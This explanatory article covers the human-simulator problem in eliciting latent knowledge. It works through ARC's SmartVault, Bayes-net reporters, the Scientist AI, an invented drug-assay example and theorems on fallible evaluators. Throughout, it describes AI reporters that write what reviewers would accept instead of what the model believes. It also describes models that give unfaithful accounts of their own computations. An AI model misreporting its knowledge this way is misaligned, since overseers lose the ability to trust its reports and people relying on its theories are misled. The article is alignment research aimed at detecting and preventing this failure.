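# The human-simulator problem in AI-written scientific theories

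## Predictors, reporters and the problem of latent knowledge

After training on enough measurements, a neural network may predict how a protein folds or what a camera will record next without being given a theory of either, but its reasons are encoded in numerical weights that people cannot read. Scientists usually want those reasons too, and one way to get them is to have the system write down the theory behind its predictions. The human-simulator problem is the risk that the system learns to write the theory people would accept, which may differ from the one its forecasts depend on.

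The *predictor* is the trained system that forecasts observations and in doing so builds some internal model of the world. The *reporter* is the part of that system, or a separate model, that turns this internal model into answers or theories people can read. Both deal with *latent variables*, which are facts about the world that have to be inferred because nobody observes them directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the planet Neptune as an example. Astronomers worked out its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. A *theory* is a written set of claims about latent variables and the mechanisms linking them to observations.

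A variable can be latent for one observer and not for another. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator. Both receive the same data, but the operator cannot interpret the raw points, so the drone may have a far more accurate model of what is in front of it. The problem concerns facts that are latent for the person asking the questions.

The standard statement of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the full argument, beginning with an example about a diamond.

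### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner does not know how to operate its many sensors and actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage scores well.

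The owner can follow some of these action sequences step by step, but many are so complicated that the owner can judge them only by the predicted footage. Suppose one of these swaps the diamond for a fake or shows the camera a false picture. The predicted footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal, so the sequence scores high and the search selects it. This can happen without malice anywhere in the system, because the search selects only for high scores.

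If a plan replaces the camera's picture with a false one, what the camera shows afterwards depends on the replacement and no longer on the stone. A predictor that gets such footage right across many complicated plans must have something in its calculations that stands for the replacement, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Every image it outputs looks fine, but the information about the tampering is in the calculations that produced it.

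More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues object that this approach may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and that it leaves people in a permanent contest with their own security system. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody found out how the trick worked.

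In the baseline proposal, the reporter, which answers questions, is a second output attached to the predictor, so it shares all the computation used to work out the situation. It is trained on questions from easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering it attempts is obvious, and human judges can label the answers with confidence. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly. This is reasonable because the predictor has already built up an understanding of the scene, and putting that understanding into words looks like the natural way to answer.

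### Bayes nets

To test the hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a map of how facts depend on one another. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second. Every node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for each combination of its parents' values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Nets* works through a murder inquiry. The node "guilty" has arrows to two others: whether the suspect's knife turns up at the scene, and whether an experienced detective has a hunch about him. The probability of any complete story is the product of the table entries along the way:

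P(guilty, knife, hunch) = P(guilty) × P(knife | guilty) × P(hunch | guilty)

A fourth node, the price of tea in China, has no arrows and changes nothing about the case.

Guilt is latent and the knife is observable, so the interesting calculation runs against the arrows, from the knife to guilt. With the encyclopedia's figures, the suspect is guilty with probability 0.304 before any evidence. Guilt and a knife at the scene occur together with probability 0.224, and innocence and a knife with probability 0.076. Once the police find the knife, the probability of guilt rises to 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.076), or about 75 per cent. This step from evidence back to causes is called *inference*. It takes a line of arithmetic in a net with three nodes, but it can take an enormous amount of computation in a large one, because the number of possible explanations grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

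### How each reporter computes an answer

The vault's predictor has a net with many nodes. Some might represent large facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others small details, such as the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor sets the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions, infers probabilities for the rest, and reads the predicted footage from them. If it predicts that the diamond will appear on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, some of those probabilities must reflect the tampering.

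The human judges have their own net, with nodes for things like diamonds and robbers. They look at the list of actions and the footage from before and after, infer what probably happened, and answer using the relevant nodes.

A *direct translator* maps the predictor's internal model into human terms. For each human concept it needs, it applies a function to the values the predictor has already inferred. Suppose the predictor has one node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator loops over the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human node to the value that covers that point. It then answers the question from the human node, and the appearance of the footage has no special role in the answer.

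A *human simulator* states what people would conclude or accept from the observations available to them. It takes only the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage from the predictor's net, then uses a copy of the human judges' reasoning to work out what they would answer. It does not use the nodes that record the doctored camera.

Here is what the two reporters do with the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

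| What happens | What a human judge says | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft, plain on camera | No | No | No |
| A theft hidden behind a perfect false picture | Yes (wrongly) | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like those in the top two rows, because people can label those with confidence. Both reporters match every label on these cases, so they have the same *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The labels therefore provide no basis for gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights little by little to lower the loss, to favour one reporter over the other. Christiano and colleagues say it is "not obvious" which reporter it would find. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces a judge's mistakes, while the direct translator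 incurs a higher loss for contradicting them. To separate the two when the labels are correct, a developer needs something beyond labels on these cases, such as a penalty on the reporter's size or running time.

If training produces the human simulator, the owner has the original problem again. The search will favour any plan that makes the camera footage convincing enough to fool a person, and the reporter will wrongly report that the plan worked.

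### What counts as a failure

A wrong answer doesn't by itself show that the reporter has failed, because the predictor may lack the relevant knowledge. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it is true, and as honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own beliefs. An honest reporter attached to a poor predictor will therefore give many false answers.

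Christiano and colleagues count a case against a training strategy only if the system understands a straightforward question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The system shows that it understands the question if it can predict how people would use the words in almost any hypothetical situation. The answer has to be wrong about something concrete. A case where a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake qualifies, but one where a thief replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not. The clearest sign that the system knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

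The problem depends on what it means for a predictor to "know" something, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives informal tests for this rather than a formal definition. One test is whether some feature of the predictor's computation reliably correlates with the fact in question, and whether the predictor forecasts better because of that correlation. In the vault example, the feature that tracks the doctored camera passes. The final decision about what counts as knowing is still left to human judgment. The paper calls this unsatisfactory but argues that it doesn't matter yet because the known failures are so blatant, which seems right for a missing diamond.

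There is some evidence that real systems hold knowledge of this kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction between direct translator and human simulator to today's language models. It cites experiments in which researchers recovered truth-related signals from a model's internal activity without using labels for which statements were true. On this reading, relevant knowledge is often present inside a model before its outputs reliably express it. This supports the premise of the vault story but leaves open which reporter a given training method would produce.

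Christiano and colleagues also limit the task to questions that already mean something to the person asking, which they call "narrow" elicitation. If events depend on something for which people have no concept, a reporter may attribute them to chance and still pass. This exemption matters little when the task is guarding a diamond. It matters more for a scientific theory, because new concepts are often what a theory contributes.

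### The builder and the breaker

The argument about the vault is one round of a game that Christiano and colleagues use as their research method. A *builder* proposes a training strategy. A *breaker* describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce there, and the breaker answers with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. In the vault round, the builder proposed training on easy questions, and the breaker replied with two mismatched Bayes nets and a human simulator. The builder may still argue that the breaker's situation is incoherent, or that training would find the good reporter. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

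The breaker needs only one coherent way the bad outcome could happen, even if it is unlikely. This is why the authors aren't troubled by the objection that no real network reasons by tidy inference in a Bayes net. They agree that a real network would be a mess of shortcuts and partial models. But a predictor *could* work by tidy inference, at least for some parts of the world, and they see no reason why a method that handles the messy case should fail in the tidy one. If anything, they expect the mess to make honest reporting harder. Christiano argues more generally in *My research methodology* that extreme toy cases are fair tests for an algorithm that has to work in every case.

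The authors set the bar this high because they fear that a method which works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. They also like the speed of working on paper, where they can try out many strategies in the time it takes to run one experiment.

A counterexample found this way shows that a strategy comes without a guarantee, since a reporter could pass all of its training and still mislead, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. Training on easy questions might well produce direct translators in practice, and the authors report that many optimists about AI safety implicitly expect something like this. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when to assume that whatever can go wrong will, warns that there are several distinct reasons for making the assumption and that people often conflate them.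 The warning applies here because someone who wants a method that holds for every possible predictor should treat one counterexample as decisive, while someone deciding whether to believe a particular system needs to know how reporters actually behave on hard cases, which only experiments can show.

A series of failed strategies does not prove that the problem has no solution. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues still offered no solution.

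### The Scientist AI

The problem with the vault's reporter, which answers questions about a diamond, also arises for whole theories. The main design in which it does so is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system is meant to be non-agentic, with no goals of its own, and to explain the world from observations instead of acting in it or trying to please people. Its world model generates theories about what causes what, written as statements in ordinary or formal language. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, which favours short theories, and the data adjust this to give the *posterior* probability by which the theory is weighted. An inference machine then takes a question and a candidate answer and estimates how probable the answer is, given all the weighted theories. In *Safety from Honesty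 in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the current version. They call the part that estimates probabilities the Predictor and add an Explainer, which proposes latent statements to account for an observation or support a prediction. They also reformat the training data so that "someone claimed X" stays distinct from "X". They argue that the design makes the system put its reasoning into statements people can inspect, but they concede that the network could still hold beliefs no such statement expresses, and that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved".

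## What the failure looks like when the output is a theory

The reporter in the SmartVault answers one question at a time, usually with a "yes" or a "no". A system that writes scientific theories has to give a longer account of which hidden causes exist and how they produce the measurements. It still has a predictor and a reporter, but the boundary between them can be less obvious.

### Predictor, reporter and honest theory

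In the simplest arrangement, a laboratory trains a network (the predictor) to forecast its measurements, then trains a language model (the reporter) to read the predictor's internal state and write down the theory behind the forecasts. A single language model can also do both jobs, forecasting a result in one reply and explaining it in the next. Nothing then guarantees that the explanation draws on the calculations that produced the forecast.

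The Scientist AI divides the reporter's work between its Explainer and its Predictor. In the 2026 version that Bengio and colleagues describe, the Predictor can forecast by averaging over a small sample of the Explainer's statements, or it can forecast directly. What people read therefore depends on both parts, because the Explainer determines which statements are considered and the Predictor determines how much weight each one gets. Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 that the direct forecasts would often be more precise and would generally remain uninterpretable. They compared the system to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but usually relies on quick intuitions that are hard to put into words.

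An *honest theory* is one whose claims are the ones to which the predictor itself gives most probability. This extends the definition that Friedl and colleagues give for a single answer. A theory T is honest if

P(T | data) ≥ P(T′ | data) for every rival T′ that answers the same questions.

The last condition is needed because adding a claim to a theory can never raise its probability. Without it, "the drug does something" would rank above every account of what the drug does.

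The result also depends on whether the reporter compares whole theories or individual claims. Suppose a predictor gives probability 0.3 to "the drug acts quickly, in the liver", 0.3 to "slowly, in the liver" and 0.4 to "quickly, in the kidney". "Liver" then has probability 0.6 and "quickly" has 0.7, so a reporter that chose each claim separately would write "quickly, in the liver", even though the kidney theory is more probable. When the probabilities are this close, any single theory is a poor summary, and a better report would list all three with their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues similarly intend their system to treat a published theory as a claim that somebody made, and to spread probability over the competing theories according to how well each fits direct observations.

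### A drug that only seems to work

In this invented example, a laboratory tests a drug that is supposed to lower a marker in the blood. Technicians measure the marker with an optical assay, which shines light through a treated sample and converts the light that gets through into a reading. The reading is 100 before the drug and 60 after it, but the marker hasn't changed. The drug lowers the reading by interfering with the light.

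The predictor has learned from thousands of assays, many of them on similar compounds, and gives "assay disturbance" a probability of 0.95 and "the drug works" 0.05. The reviewers who will judge the written theory have seen less. They would accept "assay disturbance" with probability 0.3 and "the drug works" with probability 0.8. (These don't add up to 1 because the reviewers judge each theory separately.) The theory that reaches the page depends on the rule for choosing it:

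| Rule for choosing | Score of "assay disturbance" | Score of "the drug works" | Theory written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's probability | 0.95 | 0.05 | Assay disturbance |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.30 | 0.80 | The drug works |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.63 | 0.43 | Assay disturbance |
| One quarter probability, three quarters acceptance | 0.46 | 0.61 | The drug works |

A direct translator follows the top rule, and a human simulator follows the one below it. The mixed rules show how much weight acceptance can carry before the system stops choosing the honest theory. With these numbers, it switches to "the drug works" once acceptance carries more than about 64 per cent of the weight. If the predictor's probabilities were closer, at 0.6 and 0.4, that threshold would fall to about 29 per cent. A modest reward for pleasing reviewers therefore does most damage on open questions, where scientists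 would most want the system's help.

### Three different failures

If the drug in the example really did lower the marker, the predictor would still put 0.95 on "assay disturbance" because its data include so many interfering compounds, and the reporter would output that. The theory would be false but honest. Bengio and colleagues' use of "honest" allows for this. They note that the posterior can be mistaken because the data are too few or the prior is bad, and that a network with limited computing power only approximates the posterior. More data or computation may fix an honest mistake, but changing the reporter won't.

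A theory that the reporter chose because people would accept it needs a different remedy. Better data may raise the predictor's confidence in "assay disturbance" from 0.95 to 0.999 without changing the report, because the reviewers' opinions determine what the human simulator writes.

The reporter can also write a true theory that the predictor doesn't use. Suppose the drug works, but the predictor wrongly favours "assay disturbance" and the reporter copies the reviewers' correct view. The theory then misleads the reviewers about what the forecasts are based on, and they may trust forecasts about other drugs that depend on the predictor's mistake.

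When language models explain how they add, they correctly describe a method they didn't use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds. One pathway through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another produces the exact last digit, a mechanism that *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also summarises. For 36 + 59, the first would give something in the nineties and the second a 5, which makes 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one, which works but isn't what the network did. More generally, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models' explanations are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision.

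Finding out which theory a predictor actually uses can be hard even here. *Modular Arithmetic* lists several accounts of how language models do sums, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a method that represents numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and says there is still no unified understanding. If researchers with full access to the weights can't agree about addition, they will probably find it even harder to identify which theory of a disease a model used to make a forecast.

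A predictor may also have good reason to use a less fundamental theory. Quantum physics applies to every molecule, but using it to calculate the behaviour of a large one takes too much computation. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect a Scientist AI with finite resources to favour chemical approximations for large molecules, and biological concepts for larger systems still. If the AI gave the quantum equations as its reason for a forecast about a cell, everything in the explanation could be true even though the forecast came from biological concepts. Readers would have no warning of where those concepts stop giving accurate predictions.

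### Comparing the theory with the forecasts

The laboratory then adds a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass and doesn't depend on light passing through the sample. If the drug works, this instrument should also read 60. But the predictor forecasts 100, the reading to which it assigns the highest probability. (Its average over both theories is 98.) The forecast is 40 points away from the reading implied by the reporter's written theory, so it isn't based on that theory.

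Reviewers can make this check without running the mass spectrometer, because both numbers come from the system. The mismatch shows only that the theory isn't the predictor's own. Reviewers have to take the measurement to learn which number is right, and a reading of 60 would show that the predictor had made an honest mistake.

An added assumption can get a theory past the check. "The drug works" implies a reading of 60 only if the second instrument is accurate. Adding the claim that the compound inflates mass spectrometer readings by 40 makes the theory imply 100, which matches the predictor's forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this difficulty to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. He argued that a hypothesis can be tested only together with assumptions about instruments and surroundings, so a failed prediction shows that the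 hypothesis or an assumption is wrong, but not which.

Such amendments are sometimes legitimate. Astronomers discovered Neptune after they kept Newton's mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They tried the same with Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but that failed, and general relativity later explained the anomaly. A sensible precaution is to have the reporter list its assumptions about instruments before anyone chooses the second instrument, so that an assumption added afterwards to fit the forecast is easy to spot.

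Researchers already run a version of this comparison on language models, with a model's explanation of its own decision in place of a scientific theory. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each answer with its explanation. An observer, itself a language model, then guessed what the first model would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the observer's possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

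gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who improves from 70 to 79 per cent counts as a gain of 30 per cent, because 9 of the 30 missing points have been closed. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ran from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that gave the same answer, even stronger ones. This is some evidence against pure human simulation, since a reporter using only what an outsider can see should do no better than an outsider.

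But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The stated principle implies staying on course both times, so comparing the explanation with the behaviour reveals the error, just as the second instrument does for "the drug works".

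*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from open-ended prompts, where it studied unusual behaviour and mistakes. Mayne and colleagues had used two-way choices about records from tables. Before extra training, two Qwen models' explanations did not help observers. After training, they helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the models made confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change their behaviour. A scientific theory is closer to an open-ended explanation than to a reason for a two-way choice, so this result probably deserves more weight here.

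### When rival theories agree

The comparison needs an observation on which the theories differ. If the optical assay were the only way anyone measured the marker, both theories would imply a reading of 60 and the predictor would forecast 60, so "the drug works" would pass every check.

Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence is not enough to settle what to believe. More data doesn't necessarily resolve it. The encyclopedia compares theories to curves through points on a graph, where each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many that still fit.

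*Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* (Worrall, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between theories. Two theories are data equivalent if they fit the evidence collected so far, and empirically equivalent if they share every observational consequence. The two drug theories are data equivalent until somebody runs the mass spectrometer, but they are not empirically equivalent, because they imply different readings from it. The standard example of empirical equivalence is Newtonian mechanics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in one direction. No forecast could show which version a predictor uses. Worrall argues that data equivalence doesn't threaten belief in well-supported theories, because a rival built to fit the data needn't be equally well supported by them.

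That may be right about belief in theories, but a check on a reporter can fail even when the rival theories aren't empirically equivalent. They only have to agree on the observations people will actually ask about, and people have limited instruments and imaginations. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin point out that new instruments keep changing what counts as observable, so theories that look equivalent today may become distinguishable later. This is a reason to keep asking for new forecasts, but it does little to help someone who has to decide about the drug this year.

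Many philosophers also refuse to worry about rival theories that nobody has produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher replies that sceptics should first supply a rival explanation, and then scientists will consider it. This is reasonable among scientists, who have a strong incentive to publish a good rival, but less reasonable with a human simulator. The predictor may assign a probability of 0.95 to a rival theory that the reporter never writes down, so reviewers can't consider it.

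The usual tie-breakers don't help much either. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that theoretical virtues, the qualities scientists value in a theory besides its fit with the data, can resolve actual cases of underdetermination. Although these virtues may well help someone decide which theory is true, they don't show which reporter produced it, because a human simulator will tend to write theories with whatever virtues its reviewers admire.

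Two predictors can agree on every forecast and still use different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one model's variables are sure to translate into another's. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the observations, so once its value is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. The paper proves that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if each observation alone determines hers. The condition is necessary because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable, or X₂, so Alice's has to be recoverable from either.

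The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one chunk provides no further information about another. The level of a blood marker roughly qualifies if a laboratory has two sound instruments. If a compound may be disturbing one of them, that instrument's reading no longer determines the level, and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the guarantee applies, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and training could still produce a reporter that does not use it.

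### What is easier than in the vault, and what is harder

A theory such as "the drug works" has consequences for many cases, including other instruments, doses and patients, whereas "the diamond is in the room" concerns one room at one moment. A human simulator that answers separate questions can give whichever answer suits each one. A written theory stays fixed, so reviewers can compare it with any forecast they can get from the predictor. If each comparison independently had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a simulated theory, twenty comparisons would expose it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The reporter may also learn to pass these checks if developers train it against them, a problem shared by penalties on inconsistency.

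A theory's claims are harder to check than whether a diamond is missing. Anyone can see that a pedestal is empty, but far fewer people can tell whether a compound absorbs light at the wavelength an assay uses, and there may be nobody who can confidently label the central claim of a new theory. Friedl and colleagues limit their formal results to questions about the values of variables, not causal structure, and assume that the developers and the system share the same variables. A new theory can fall outside both limits, because its claims are causal and may use terms that people don't yet have (an ontology mismatch).

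Christiano and colleagues illustrate how much this leaves out with an AI that explains flu by viruses, while the people it answers to believe in miasma, or bad air. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to tell them about germs. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and people can explain such a cluster only by miasma, then "miasma was present" is the right answer, because something real caused the pattern and "miasma" is their word for it. If a bioterrorist had poisoned the guests, the right answer would be that miasma was not the cause. A reporter could answer all such questions correctly and still leave medicine with the miasma theory.

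None of these failures requires a system that wants to deceive anyone. In the assay example, it is enough to select theories by their chance of acceptance. That selection could come from a reward in training, or from a person who generates ten theories and keeps the one that colleagues like best. Friedl and colleagues state that their results cover non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI, and their proofs include the case where training feedback is perfect.

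Current models do sometimes deceive, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for it as mounting. But one result on misleading explanations points to a different cause. Mayne and colleagues examined which changes to a question most often went with a highly misleading explanation. In a task about predicting people's incomes, a change in education made such an explanation about 1.4 times as likely and a change in occupation about 1.25 times, while a change in race, sex or age made no difference. If the models were hiding their biases, the worst cases should have involved race or sex. The researchers concluded that the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the features most relevant to the task.

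## Why good feedback does not settle which reporter is learned

In the SmartVault, the training labels come from people who saw only the footage and the list of actions, so a reporter can match every label by answering as they would. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get labels from somebody who knows more, and each time they find a more sophisticated human simulator that matches the better labels too.

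### Labels from the person who set the trap

Their simplest proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault's actuators, try to fool other people watching the camera, and then label the case. Because the operator knows what really happened, the label can be right even when every observer would be wrong.

Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the label wrong, so its loss is higher, while a direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected the hack.

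A laboratory could do the same with theories. In the drug example, a chemist could prepare a compound that absorbs light at the assay's wavelength but doesn't change the blood marker, then give reviewers the readings without saying how they were produced. The reviewers might well accept "the drug works", but the chemist would label that theory false. After enough planted cases, a reporter that writes whatever reviewers accept on a first reading would do worse in training than one that writes "assay disturbance".

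But the operator devised the trick using ordinary human concepts, and an observer could follow an explanation of it. A reporter can therefore simulate a much more thorough observer, one who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. Simulating a perfectly thorough observer would take too much computation. If the operator encrypted a message, for instance, an observer could need exponentially long to work out what it said. So Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that does the best inference it can within human concepts. It misses a hack only when the predictor also misses it, and in those cases the direct translator is wrong too, so no example in the training set favours the direct translator any more.

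The thorough simulator fails later, when a powerful AI runs the vault and uses knowledge that people lack. The attack might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that nobody has discovered. In the laboratory, the same kind of reporter would identify every disturbance known to chemistry, including those these reviewers had forgotten. It would still write "the drug works" if the disturbance came from an effect nobody had described. Many laboratories would be glad to have it, but it could never report a discovery that only the predictor had made.

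### Science with AI assistants

The next proposal is to expand what people know before they label anything. AI assistants help them run experiments, consider arguments and propose hypotheses, and a person then operates the vault using this improved understanding. Christiano and colleagues call this process "doing science". They assume, in the proposal's favor, that the assistants are honest and that developers can train them safely, for example by breaking each task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

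This defeats the thorough simulator, which has only the old human concepts. Once the assisted scientists discover the transistor effect, the operator can use it in an attack, and a reporter that lacks the concept gets the label wrong. Likewise, chemists who discovered a new kind of assay disturbance could plant examples of it among the theories they label.

The simulator that replaces it copies the best-informed people the developers can produce within their budget. It does as much inference as it can with every concept that assisted science reaches within that budget. As far as the people and their assistants can tell, all its answers in training are correct. If it wrote theories, it would write the one that a very good, well-equipped scientific community would accept. It fails only where the predictor has learned something that this community hasn't.

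### Gradient descent against science

Whether such a gap would exist depends on how the two sides learn. Gradient descent changes a predictor's weights in whatever way improves its forecasts, even if no person could understand the change, while people doing science make only changes they understand. Christiano and colleagues see no direct correspondence between these two kinds of change, so either process could be the more efficient way to gain a given piece of knowledge. If gradient descent is more efficient for some of what the predictor knows, then assistants good enough to teach people all of it may take much more computation to train than the predictor did.

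They illustrate this with protein folding. Suppose one team trains a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the neural network that predicts protein shapes, and another trains a model that can explain why a particular protein folds the way it does. They find it "very plausible" that the explaining model would cost significantly more. They also describe a possible future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, but people know little about those networks except that they predict well.

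How much computation this takes matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more than an AI system without any safeguards would. They worry that someone would otherwise have a strong incentive to build the unsafe version. In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), limited resources are the only obstacle to people understanding the missing facts, which they could eventually do with enough time or help.

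This argument rests on plausibility and has no measurements to support it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* accepts that the argument would fail if groups of people doing science could be shown to learn anything that gradient descent can. Better AI assistants would make human-style science cheaper, but the same advances would probably improve predictors too, so progress in AI doesn't obviously close the gap. The budget also matters less in some settings. A company with a promising drug might be willing to spend ten years finding out how it works, but it would then have found the theory by ordinary research and would no longer need the reporter to reveal it.

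The difficulty is greatest when the hidden knowledge is itself a theory. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of the laws of gravity. A network might learn these laws quite accurately because they help it make predictions, but developers would struggle to design a reward that gets it to explain them clearly and honestly. Any score has to be computed from things the developers can check, and the network can learn to produce whatever output scores best. Unless the developers already know the laws, they can't mark the explanation against them and may end up marking how convincing it sounds. One response, which Christiano and colleagues try next, is to choose theories by how well people can predict with them.

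### The problem as a diagram

A run of failed proposals could mean that nobody has had the right idea yet. Friedl and colleagues therefore look for a general result, using *causal influence diagrams*. These are Bayes nets with added square nodes for decisions and diamond-shaped nodes for rewards. Round nodes still stand for facts about the world. An arrow from a node into a decision means that whoever makes the decision knows that node's value.

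Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the diagram has arrows from these to its answer. Sunshine influences the measurements, so arrows also run from sunshine to them. But the developers have no record of the sunshine, so their reward can't depend on it directly, and there is no arrow from sunshine to the reward. For the drug, there is likewise no arrow from "this compound disturbs the assay" to the reviewers' score.

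The diagrams also represent changes in circumstances, such as a move to a hotter country, by replacing the probabilities at some nodes. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check the answers against another weather station. A *robustly capable* system stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from its other information. More exactly, a system is robustly capable over a range of circumstances if it gives the answers with the highest expected reward in each of them. Training covers only some of the circumstances in that range.

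### Honest answers and true answers

Developers usually can't read a system's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. They might instead reward true answers and hope for honest ones. Friedl and colleagues use a football referee to separate two reasons why an honest answer can be false, which are wrong information and a wrong picture of the world. In the first case, the referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time and repeats one of their wrong calls. In the second, the linesmen are perfect, but the referee believes that somebody has bribed them and overrules a correct call.

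If neither fault is present, honest answers and true answers are the same. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the available information is enough to settle a question, a sufficiently capable system's best guess is always right. The proof builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that a system that performs almost optimally under a wide range of changes must have learned an almost accurate causal model of its environment.

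Rewarding truth can encourage honesty even when the available information doesn't settle the question. If a referee earned a bonus for each call that an infallible video review later confirmed, the best policy would be to call whatever seemed most likely. *Proper scoring rules* encourage forecasters to give honest probabilities in a similar way. But these rules require the true outcome, which developers don't have for a latent variable. Scientists judging a new theory don't know the true answer either, so the reward has to come from fallible reviewers.

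### When the reviewers make mistakes

Friedl and colleagues call a reviewer's mistake *learnable* if, given all the information available to the system, the reviewer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose that for one family of compounds, the reporter's information makes "assay disturbance" 70 per cent likely, but reviewers favour that theory in only 40 per cent of cases and "the drug works" in the other 60. An honest reporter then earns the reward 40 per cent of the time, and a human simulator 60 per cent.

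Their Theorem 5.1 generalizes this. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest, because the answer that earns the most reward is the one the evaluator is expected to give. The proof assumes that answers affect nothing in the world except the reward. That assumption fits a single round of review better than a research programme, where a published theory changes which experiments people run next.

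Random labelling errors do much less harm than errors that follow a pattern. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, neither reporter can predict them, and both disagree with 100 labels. If the errors follow a pattern, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator still disagrees with 100. Any penalty meant to favour the direct translator must then outweigh the loss from those 100 disagreements.

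One view in the discussion of *a problem and three ideas* is that the two reporters must do exactly equally well on the labels, since otherwise training will produce the one that predicts people. Christiano and colleagues, however, expect that a training method that reliably found the direct translator with perfect labels would also find it with a few wrong ones, but they can't say how many.

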